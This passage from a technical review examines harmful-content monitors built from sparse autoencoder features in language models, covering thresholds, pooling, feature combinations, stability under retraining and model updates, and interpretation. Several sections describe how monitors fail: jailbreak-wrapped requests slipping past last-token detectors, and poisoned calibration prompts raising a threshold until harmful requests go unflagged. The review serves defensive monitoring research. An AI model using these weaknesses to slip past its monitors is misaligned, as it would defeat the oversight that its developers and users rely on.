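Finally, the developer scores held-out harmless texts and sets the threshold as low as possible without flagging more than an acceptable share of them. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* sets a target of at most 5%, which is reasonable for an experiment with 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts but would produce too many false alarms in a commercial service. A much lower target requires much more harmless data. Even if a detector flags none of 6,000 random harmless texts, the developer can only be about 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below 0.05%.

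Fang and colleagues set the weights without a regression. They typically keep the 32 features with the highest $s_i$ and use $s_i$ as each feature's weight. This is quick, and a reviewer can see where each weight came from without knowing about the other 31. But the weights don't account for overlap, so if two features fire on the same texts, the combined score includes the same evidence twice. They also report that a random forest, a more flexible way of combining the same features, performed about as well.

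Fang and colleagues' detector scores each token as the model writes it and stops the answer when a score passes the threshold. It therefore adds up only features that fire on the same token, while a max-pooled sum can combine a feature that fires on an insult in the first line with one that fires on a threat in the last. They measured performance by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On three sets of prompts, the detector averaged 90.8, against 88.6 for the best model that judges finished text. On three sets of responses, it averaged 84.3, against 78.0.

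Most of the detector's lead on responses comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no rival scored above 63.7. On the other two datasets it averaged about 82, slightly below the 84 of a rival that also works token by token. Fang and colleagues chose their features using texts from public safety benchmarks, so the detector may have had an advantage in matching how those benchmarks define harm. The comparison also lacks a plain dense probe on the same activations, so it can't show how much of the result is due to the features.

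### Why max-pooling suits features

Bricken and colleagues used max-pooling in their bioweapons classifiers, which allowed features to beat raw activations on all their synthetic datasets. Tillman and Mossing also found that max-pooling greatly improved detectors built on features, but it made their dense probes worse. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise got poor results from pooling raw activations.

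A feature is zero on most tokens and has roughly one meaning, so its highest value in a text measures how strongly that concept appeared at any point. An entry of the raw activation vector has no such meaning, and the model may represent harm as a pattern across several entries, which max-pooling can destroy.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and harm appears as a high first entry with a low second one, so that $x_1 - x_2$ measures it. A harmful text has the tokens (2, 0) and (2, 2), and a harmless text has (2, 2) and (0, 0). Pooling by keeping the highest value of each entry across tokens gives (2, 2) for both texts, so no classifier that uses only the pooled values can tell them apart. A feature that computes $x_1 - x_2$ on each token before pooling gives 2 for the harmful text, from its first token, and 0 for the harmless one.

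A fairer rival for pooled features is a dense probe that also gets to use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues built one that learns which tokens to attend to:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The learned vector $v$ measures the evidence on a token, and the learned vector $q$ determines how much that token counts. With last-token values only, feature-based detectors beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. Max-pooling the features raised this to 19.6%. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the attention probe was added to the ordinary probes and both kinds of detector could use either all tokens or only the last one. More than half of the apparent benefit of pooled features had come from comparing a detector that used the whole prompt with one that used a single token.

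Pooling can also add noise. Bricken and colleagues estimate that it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which makes overfitting easier. Their last-token version did better on human-written prompts. On film reviews, Tillman and Mossing got better results from features at the last token, probably because the model has gathered the review's overall sentiment there.

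Long texts also give features more chances to fire by mistake. If a feature fires by mistake on one token in 10,000, and these mistakes are independent, it will misfire at least once in about 1% of 100-token texts and 39% of 5,000-token texts. A threshold set on short prompts would therefore be too low for long ones.

### From one feature to fifty at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the experiment that bears most directly on how many features a safety monitor needs. They wanted to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model refused. They expected a few well-chosen features to do better than a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a dense probe has more freedom to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

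The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They also turned prompts with harmful wording into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

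A separate set of 3,850 examples tested distribution shift. Its prompts came from other sources, including a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse because they look toxic. It also used different jailbreaks and harmless disguises, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. A detector that had only learned to recognise the training jailbreaks would do badly on this set.

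The detectors read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Public SAEs for this model had not been trained on the model's side of conversations, so the team also fine-tuned them on chat data to give the features a better chance of working well. Taking the maximum over tokens generally worked slightly better than the alternatives, but reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well. The team suspects that the model gathers information about the request at that token.

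The dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Overfitting doesn't explain this, since an overfitted detector does well on its training data. No feature in the dictionary matched "harmful intent" closely enough.

The team tried combining $k$ features, with $k$ from 2 to 50, and most of the gap to the dense probe had closed by about $k = 5$. With around 20 features, the detector fitted the training set almost perfectly and did nearly as well on new prompts of the same kind. But it was still distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAE closed only about half of the gap.

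The selection rule does not seem to be the cause. Smith and colleagues also chose features with L1 regression, adjusting the penalty until about $k$ nonzero weights remained and then refitting those weights without a penalty. This method can pick features that complement one another, but it gave similar results to ranking by difference in means.

Part of the loss comes from the SAE's reconstruction, before anyone selects features. The team trained a dense probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which contains everything the SAE's features can express, and compared it with a probe on the original activations. Using the public SAE's reconstruction lowered AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the shifted set. With the fine-tuned SAE, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. The SAEs therefore fail to reconstruct information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered a good deal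 on new ones, and adding more features from the same dictionary can't recover it.

The team offers several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even with a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly. Or accidental patterns in the data may have their own features, in which case sparsity doesn't protect against them. The team can't tell these explanations apart from this experiment and guesses that several of them contribute.

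Features did contribute to the dense probe's strong results. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features fired on question marks. This led the team to discover that only the harmless set contained questions, and they cleaned up the formatting before training any of the final detectors. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned the same shortcut. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem in other ways, given more time. Because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

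### A thousand features, or the whole dictionary

On first reading, Tillman and Mossing's results favour much larger combinations. Their moderation data was 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. They trained on 80% of the passages and compared different numbers of features and different penalties. About 1,000 features was roughly the best choice regardless of how much training data they used.

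Performance changed little with the number of features. For harassment, with the most training data, ten features were competitive with a thousand. The test set had only 149 harassing passages, so catching one more raises recall by 0.7 points, and small differences between settings may well be noise. A thousand features is also a lot for this amount of data. If the training set had the same share of harassment as the test set, it held about 600 harassing passages and about 1,200 passages in total after balancing, little more than one per feature. Such a fit depends heavily on the penalty, although Tillman and Mossing saw no difference between L1 and L2.

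Their result is therefore compatible with Smith and colleagues'. In both experiments, a few features achieved most of the available performance, and the many remaining features added a little. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that larger values of $k$ gave better detectors on average across their 113 tasks. They settled on $k = 16$ for readability and $k = 128$ for performance. But when they used held-out data to choose between feature-based detectors and five ordinary methods, they selected the feature-based detectors on only 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

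A small $k$ also saves computation. An SAE that keeps only the largest values on each token, like Tillman and Mossing's, has to compute every feature to find them. For monitoring, the team replaced this rule with a fixed cut-off. Whether a feature is kept then no longer depends on the others, so a ten-feature monitor could compute only those ten.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, kept every feature in the dictionary, between about 16,000 and 131,000 of them. They summed each feature's values over all tokens, rather than max-pooling, and replaced the sum with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. They then fitted logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which leaves nearly all the weights nonzero. Every feature set to 1 adds its full weight to the score, and a long text may have thousands of them.

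Gallifant and colleagues report that this method beat both last-token dense probes and word counts on most of their tasks, which included detecting jailbreaks and toxic text. Their detailed results for toxicity in several languages are closer than this suggests. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.794 for the full dictionary and 0.792 for the dense probe. At an earlier layer, the dense probe scored higher, at 0.772 compared with 0.759.

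The evidence for using every feature instead of a short list is also mixed. The full dictionary had the highest peak scores, but lists of 10, 20 or 50 features had a higher average F1 and varied less when the team trained on one language and tested on another. In their own experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting pooled features to ones and zeros made the detectors worse. They also point out that Gallifant and colleagues only compared a method that reads every token with dense probes that read a single token.

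### What "width" means in a 2026 jailbreak study

A more recent result seems to count against large combinations. Doda (2026) found in *Before the Last Token* that wider detectors do not reliably catch more jailbreaks. Each detector takes the raw activation at the last token of the prompt, without using an SAE dictionary, compresses it to a shorter list of $w$ numbers, and classifies the prompt from those. Width here means $w$, whereas in work on SAEs it usually means the size of the dictionary.

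Doda trained these detectors on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three open models. With $w = 64$, they caught about 95% of new plain harmful requests. He then wrapped the same kinds of request in jailbreak templates to make 900 prompts, and increased the width. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each detector caught.

| Width w | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
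| 64 | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| 128 | 74.3% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| 256 | 75.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| 512 | 76.3% | 91.9% | 56.2% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 87.6% | 55.7% |

Llama's detector improved steadily, Mistral's went up and down, and OLMo's got worse. Doda gives false-positive rates only for the narrowest detectors, which flagged 23% to 36% of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous. Some of Llama's gain could therefore have come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

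This is consistent with the finding that 20 features fit better than one, because going from one feature to 20 lets a detector use concepts it couldn't use before. Doda's narrowest detector already draws on every entry of the activation, so widening it mainly gives it more room to fit the same training prompts, which contained no jailbreaks. When he compared the missed jailbreaks with harmless training prompts, 96% to 98% of the average difference (measured by squared length) lay in directions that the narrowest detectors ignored. A combination of features fitted only to plain requests could have the same weakness, however large $k$ is.

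Which token the detector read mattered more than the width. Doda could locate the original harmful request in 279 of the missed prompts. In all 279, the detector scored above its threshold somewhere within the request, but not at the last token. Taking the detector's highest score over all tokens caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged all the harmless prompts.

That failure is only a limited warning about max-pooling. Doda had trained the detector on last tokens only and kept its threshold of 0.5, so neither the training nor the threshold accounted for the scores it gives in the middle of harmless sentences. The procedure for features pools their values before fitting the weights and setting the threshold, so both reflect how high the pooled values go on harmless texts.

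Doda got much better results by modelling how the activations change across the user's message, with one statistical model for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. The method, again trained only on plain prompts, caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token detectors had missed, and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts. He presents it as a way to diagnose the misses and does not claim it is ready to use as a monitor.

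## Testing whether the combination is more stable

A detector that does well on its test set can do worse when users phrase requests differently or write in another language. It can also do worse when the developer retrains the sparse autoencoder and gets different features, or when the company updates the monitored model and the same prompt produces different activations. One argument for combining features is that their errors partly cancel out, so a sum should suffer less from these changes than a single feature does.

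Each kind of change needs its own test.

| What changes | How to test it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or language | Rewrite or translate labelled texts, and keep the detector and its threshold as they are | Recall and false-positive rate before and after |
| The dictionary | Train several SAEs from different random starting points, and repeat the selection and fitting on each | Scores and alerts on the same texts, and the features behind them |
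| The monitored model | Run the same prompts through the old and new versions, with the detector and threshold frozen | Recall and false-positive rate at the old threshold, as well as AUROC |

To find out whether combining features helps, the developer has to test a single-feature detector and a weighted combination under the same change. Published studies rarely do this.

### Why averaging steadies a score

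Suppose $n$ features respond to harm equally well. On any text, feature $i$ has the value it ought to have plus an error $e_i$. The errors average zero, each has variance $v$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. The error in the mean of the $n$ features then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\,n v + n(n-1)\,r v\,\Big] = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

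In the square brackets, $nv$ is the sum of the features' variances, and $n(n-1)rv$ is the sum of the covariances over the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of features, each with covariance $rv$. As $n$ grows, $(1-r)/n$ shrinks towards zero, but $r$ does not change.

With $r = 0.2$ and 20 features, the variance of the mean is $0.24v$, so its standard deviation is about 0.49 of a single feature's. Adding more features cannot reduce this fraction below $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. The table gives the standard deviation of the mean as a fraction of a single feature's.

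| Number of features | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Unless the errors are nearly independent, going from 20 features to 1,000 hardly steadies the score at all.

$r$ also depends on the kind of change. Two features might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary English but both stop firing on French, as the "living room" feature did, so translation would push $r$ towards 1. If a change lowers every feature's value, the errors no longer average zero, and averaging the features can't remove the error they share.

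Fitted weights can make the combination less stable than a single feature. Suppose two features overlap heavily, their errors each have variance $v$ and a correlation of 0.9, and the fit gives them weights of 5 and −4 because the difference between them happens to separate a few hard training texts. The error in their weighted sum has variance $25v + 16v - 2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.9v = 5v$, five times that of one feature with a weight of 1. The penalty on the weights discourages pairs like this, which is a reason not to make it too weak.

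### Changes in wording and language

Most tests of features under distribution shift compare many features against a dense probe. They help a developer decide whether to use features at all, but provide only indirect evidence about whether twenty features are more stable than one.

Classifiers using features outperformed those using raw activations in one of Bricken and colleagues' tests of bioweapons classifiers. The team converted a set of synthetic prompts into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. AUROC on the converted prompts was 0.96 with features and 0.90 with raw activations, a larger gap than on the originals. In another example, the raw-activation classifier labelled a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia differently when it was written plainly and when it was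 written in misspelled shorthand. The feature-based classifier correctly labelled the shorthand version harmless.

Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. They trained their dictionary on extra biology text, which gives features an advantage over raw activations on this subject. Raw activations from the larger of their two models did slightly better than features on prompts written by people, which also differed from the synthetic training data. Kantamneni and colleagues add that the team max-pooled the raw activations as well as the features, so part of the features' advantage elsewhere may come from a weak baseline.

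Kantamneni and colleagues tested detectors on shifted versions of eight tasks. They changed the language of the texts in three tasks. In three others, about historical figures, they altered the form of the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the last two, a grammar task and a logic task, they used existing test sets that are extreme versions of those tasks. They trained the detectors on the ordinary version of each task and tested them on 300 shifted examples. The dense probe generally did better than the feature-based detector, as it did on DeepMind's shifted prompts.

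On three of these tasks, the team also compared eight features with one, and the single feature did better on two of them. The averaging argument predicts the opposite. It probably failed here because it assumes that the features are equally good. A language model had picked the single feature as the most relevant of the eight, and some of the others had little to do with the task.

Tillman and Mossing ran four tests on their moderation data, two for harassment and two for violence. They trained on only part of the passages, either the English ones or those in one format (single messages or multi-turn conversations), and then tested on both parts. They compared methods that did equally well on the familiar part, so that higher initial accuracy didn't count in a method's favor. In two of the four tests, max-pooled features did worse on the unfamiliar part than a dense probe did. The gap appeared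 mainly on non-English passages, and the methods were closer together when only the format changed.

Tillman and Mossing did better than features in these tests by adding a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and training a dense probe on the last token of the combined text. This matched or beat the ordinary dense probe in all four tests. However, the model has to process the passage again with the question attached, which uses up some of the computation that reading activations saves.

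Features helped with unfamiliar languages in Anthropic's test but hurt in OpenAI's. Bricken and colleagues translated the same prompts, so only the language changed, while OpenAI's non-English passages may also have differed from the English ones in content. Another difference is that OpenAI's dictionary was not trained on any extra text related to the task. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

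### Personal data at Rakuten

Features did better in a commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To avoid using customers' personal data, the team trained the detector only on English and Japanese text generated by a language model. It then tested the detector on real messages, which varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data.

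A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message. An SAE converts the model's activations into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to predict whether each token belongs to one of the four types of personal data. The classifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on feature values. A feature therefore has no fixed weight from which to calculate its contribution, as it would in a weighted sum.

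The feature-based detector had higher recall on real messages than any of the detectors on raw activations, and the change from invented to real text affected it considerably less. One of the raw-activation detectors was also a random forest, so a forest's averaging can't explain the whole advantage. Among the raw-activation detectors, attention probes came closest.

The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to do the same job directly. It matched the feature-based detector when a hit had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Features were the steadiest way to use Llama's activations, but a conventional text classifier was at least as good. Goodfire argues for features because a company already running Llama and the SAE can add more detectors at almost no extra cost.

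Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in this result. Its researchers say they were surprised that features beat raw activations, and they offer several explanations. The shift from invented to real data may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The dictionary was only 8 times as long as the activation vector, compared with about 32 times in most earlier work, which may have reduced feature splitting. The detector also had to locate personal data within a message, whereas most earlier detectors classified whole prompts. Finally, much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. On invented text, features did better than raw activations in Japanese and in the two languages mixed, but not in English alone. This fits the explanation about Japanese, although the team used different SAEs for these comparisons. The study did not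 include a single-feature detector, so it can't show how much of the stability came from combining features.

### Retrained dictionaries

Training an SAE begins with random numbers in its matrices, which the random seed determines. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

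The features come out in a different order each time, so the two researchers paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

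For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. With nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Features found in more dictionaries tended to have better labels, but some unmatched features were readable too. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The closest feature in the other dictionary fired on single characters inside longer words. A developer who builds a detector on a feature as narrow as the first one may find no equivalent after retraining.

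Smaller dictionaries agree more across training runs. In an extreme case, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3% of features matched across five training runs of a dictionary with only 15 features. Fifteen features are too few for most monitoring, though, because each would have to cover a very broad concept. Barez and colleagues note that rare and context-specific features vary most between seeds, which is a problem for detectors aimed at rare dangers.

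A developer can estimate how likely a particular feature is to reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, but most features were not close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

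The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones, and mostly on surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. They also mattered less to the reconstruction, which got only slightly worse even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone, so a feature's description gives some indication of whether it is unstable.

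### The same score from different features

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, as a group, covered much the same part of the activation space each time, although the individual features did not reappear. The SAEs had divided up a shared region in different ways. A weighted combination may therefore be able to produce the same score from a different set of features.

Detectors built on two dictionaries can give the same score even if the dictionaries share no features. For example, suppose an activation has three entries, (2, 1, 3), and their sum measures harm. One dictionary has a feature for each entry, with the values 2, 1 and 3, so a detector with three weights of 1 gives a score of 6. Another dictionary has a single feature that points equally along all three entries. Its direction is $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$ and its value is $6/\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.46, so a detector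 with one weight of $\sqrt{3}$ also gives 6. This feature's similarity to each of the other three is 0.58, which is too low for them to count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Yet detectors for ordinary concepts were about equally accurate at every size, and the smaller training sets sometimes gave higher accuracy.

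Those detectors used one feature each, so a developer who can choose a new feature after retraining may get similar accuracy without combining features. But the developer loses the old feature and whatever reviewers have learned about when it fires by mistake. The same loss occurs in a combination for each feature that doesn't reappear after retraining.

Two detectors with equal accuracy can also flag different texts. If each is right on 90% of texts but they make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20% of texts. A developer who retrains a dictionary should therefore compare the old and new detectors text by text.

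One way to reduce the problem is to build a dictionary from features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Its reconstructions were nearly as good as those of an ordinary SAE. The drawback is the extra computation, as Barez and colleagues point out for any method that combines several seeds.

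### Updates of the monitored model

A company can avoid retraining its dictionary while it keeps the same model. When it updates the model, even a frozen monitor receives different activations. The 2026 studies of this problem mostly test dense probes.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models for four tasks, including detecting harmful requests and personal data, then froze the probes and updated the models in up to twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal data and 8% of cases for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes.

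New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there but in a different direction. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones.

AUROC misses another common failure, in which a fixed threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold unchanged through 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 tests. In ten of them the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test it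 fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, and recall dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all of these cases, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18.

As with Munigety's name detectors, the scores kept roughly the same order, but the old threshold was no longer appropriate. In the nine-text example from the start, adding 0.15 to every score would leave AUROC at 0.85 but double the false-positive rate at the 0.5 threshold, from 0.2 to 0.4.

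Shire and Kim repaired the probe by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and using the new scores to reset the probe's threshold. This brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine tests where they report it. Duan's type of repair preserved AUROC but often left the false-positive rate well off target. Resetting the threshold requires the developer to protect the stored prompts, however. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

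*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports steady AUROC on updated models, but a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead makes the probe's inputs less dependent on the model version by describing each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. This substantially reduced the damage from fine-tuning a model to refuse more requests.

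There is less evidence about SAE features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested an existing SAE on versions of Gemma 3 1B with half of their weights removed. The share of the activations' variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1% to only 2.4% with one removal method, but to 7.7% with another, which also cut the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. A detector that adds up positive contributions would probably score harmful texts lower after such a change and miss more of them. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) warns that quantisation can also damage features without clearly changing perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

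None of these studies compares one feature with a weighted sum after an update. Averaging should help if the update changes each feature's value differently. But if the update raises or lowers most of them together, the combined score will move too, and the developer will have to reset the threshold, just as with a single feature.

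## Explaining a combined score: what gets harder and why

When a single-feature detector raises an alert, the reviewer has one label to check against one place in the text. With a weighted combination, the reviewer has a list of contributions. Suppose a small harassment detector with no offset and a threshold of 2.0 gives a message a score of 2.4:

| Feature label | Value | Weight | Contribution |
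|---|---|---|---|
| Insults aimed at a person | 9 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Threats | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Literary criticism | 2 | −0.20 | −0.4 |
| Score | | | 2.4 |

This list explains the alert well. The contributions are exact and add up to the score. Without the insults the score would be 0.6, and without the threats it would be 1.4, so the alert needed both. The reviewer can look up the token where each feature peaked, read the insult and the threat, and decide whether the alert was right.

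The list shows how the monitor calculated its score, but not why the model behaved as it did. Guo and colleagues compared each feature's probe weight with the effect of pushing the model's activations slightly along that feature's direction. For the features with the largest weights, the weight typically overstated the effect more than a hundredfold. The rest of this section is about explaining the score, which is easier than explaining the model's behavior but also becomes difficult as the list grows.

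### When no single feature is responsible

A larger detector could give the same message a score of 2.4 with no contribution above 0.3. Removing any one feature would leave at least 2.1, still above the threshold, so the alert doesn't depend on any particular feature. To cancel it, the reviewer would have to discount several features at once, and usually many different combinations would work. The table assumes that all the contributions are equal.

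| Features | Contribution of each | Fewest removals that cancel the alert | Different sets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 2 | 28 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 3 | 560 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 7 | 18,643,560 |

With four features, the reviewer can check each one, knowing that a single mistake would overturn the alert. With 40, overturning it takes mistakes in any seven features. There are 18 million possible sets of seven, and the reviewer has no basis for singling out one as the reason for the alert.

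Real contributions are unequal, so a reviewer can start with the largest. This helps more when contributions fall off quickly after the first few. If the top five add up to 1.2 out of a score of 2.4, they make up half of the score but would not have raised the alert alone. Negative contributions make such percentages even less reliable. If the positive contributions total 6.4 and the negative ones −4.0, the score is still 2.4, and a single feature that contributes 1.2 accounts for half of it but less than a fifth of the evidence for harm.

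Max-pooling makes scores on long texts even harder to explain. Forty features may each peak on a different token, and then the reviewer can't see the problem in any one passage.

Some of this difficulty comes with the benefits of combining features. If no single feature can cancel an alert, the monitor is also less likely to miss a case because one feature fails to fire. A developer who wants that protection has to accept that some alerts will have no main reason.

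### Weights that the data do not settle

The contributions depend on the weights, and the training texts may not determine what those are. Suppose features A and B are nearly identical and both have the value 0.8 on some text. Three different pairs of weights give the same score:

| Weights (A, B) | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
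| (5, −2) | 4.0 | −1.6 | 2.4 |

Any two weights that add up to 3 give the same result on every text where A and B agree. The three detectors raise the same alerts, but a reviewer would attribute them to A in the first detector and to B in the second, and in the third would read B as a sign that the text is harmless.

A penalty on the weights narrows the choice without really settling it. An L1 penalty rules out (5, −2), whose absolute values add up to 7, but it can't separate (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2), which all add up to 3. An L2 penalty gives a unique answer, (1.5, 1.5), because that pair has the smallest sum of squares. The equal weights result from the penalty and are not evidence that the two features matter equally. Near-duplicates are a practical concern because, as Zhang and Wang found, the features with the largest share of the activation tend to be redundant.

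A weight also depends on which other features are in the sum. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of flu vaccination, which can be positively or negatively associated with flu risk depending on whether the model also includes facts such as old age. Some invented numbers show how this happens:

| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
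|---|---|---|
| Older | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

Vaccinated people catch flu less often than unvaccinated people in both age groups but more often overall, because older people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to catch flu. A model that predicts flu therefore gives vaccination a negative weight if it includes age and a positive weight if it doesn't.

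A feature's weight in a monitor can likewise change sign when a developer increases $k$ from 20 to 50. A feature for chemistry might have a positive weight in the shorter list, where it stands in for dangerous chemistry, and a negative weight in the longer list, which also has a feature for explosives. Refitting the detector with slightly different values of $k$, and on random samples of the training texts, will show which weights keep their sign. A reviewer should be wary of explanations that rely on weights that don't.

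### Weights that correct other features

Even a stable weight can mislead. A linear classifier can give a large weight to an input that contains none of the signal it is meant to detect, because that input helps cancel noise in another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014).

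For example, a monitor might use two features. Feature A, labelled "violence", is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, plus 1 if the text is fiction. Feature B, labelled "fiction", is 1 for fiction and 0 for everything else. Harmful fiction, harmless fiction, harmful nonfiction and harmless nonfiction are equally common.

| Text | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, plainly worded | 1 | 0 | 1 |
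| Harmful request, framed as fiction | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless fiction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other harmless text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weights of 1 on A and −1 on "fiction" separate harmful from harmless texts perfectly. The negative weight removes the part of A's value that comes from fiction. A reviewer who sees it will probably conclude that fiction is a sign of a harmless request, but exactly half of the fiction in the table is harmful, the same share as in the other texts.

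Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into what they call a pattern. For a detector with one score $s$, a simple form of the pattern is the covariance of each feature's value with that score:

$$a_i = \mathrm{Cov}(m_i,\, s)$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.25 for A and 0 for B, which correctly shows that only A goes with harm. The weights are still the right numbers for calculating the score. The pattern helps identify which features tend to be high when the score is high. Correlations between inputs and other arbitrary factors can still affect the signs of such patterns, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only their sizes.

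A developer who picks features by their difference in means has some protection. They would never select Feature B, because its mean is the same on harmful and harmless texts. Fitting an L1 penalty to the whole dictionary does not filter features this way. The problem may also be milder in practice than in the example. In partly simulated brain recordings, inputs without any signal rarely got large weights. The developer can easily check for it by printing each feature's signed difference in means next to its weight. A feature with a large weight and almost no difference in means is probably correcting another one.

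### Errors in the labels

So far the labels have all been right. Suppose instead that each label is right 90% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance that ten labels are all right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

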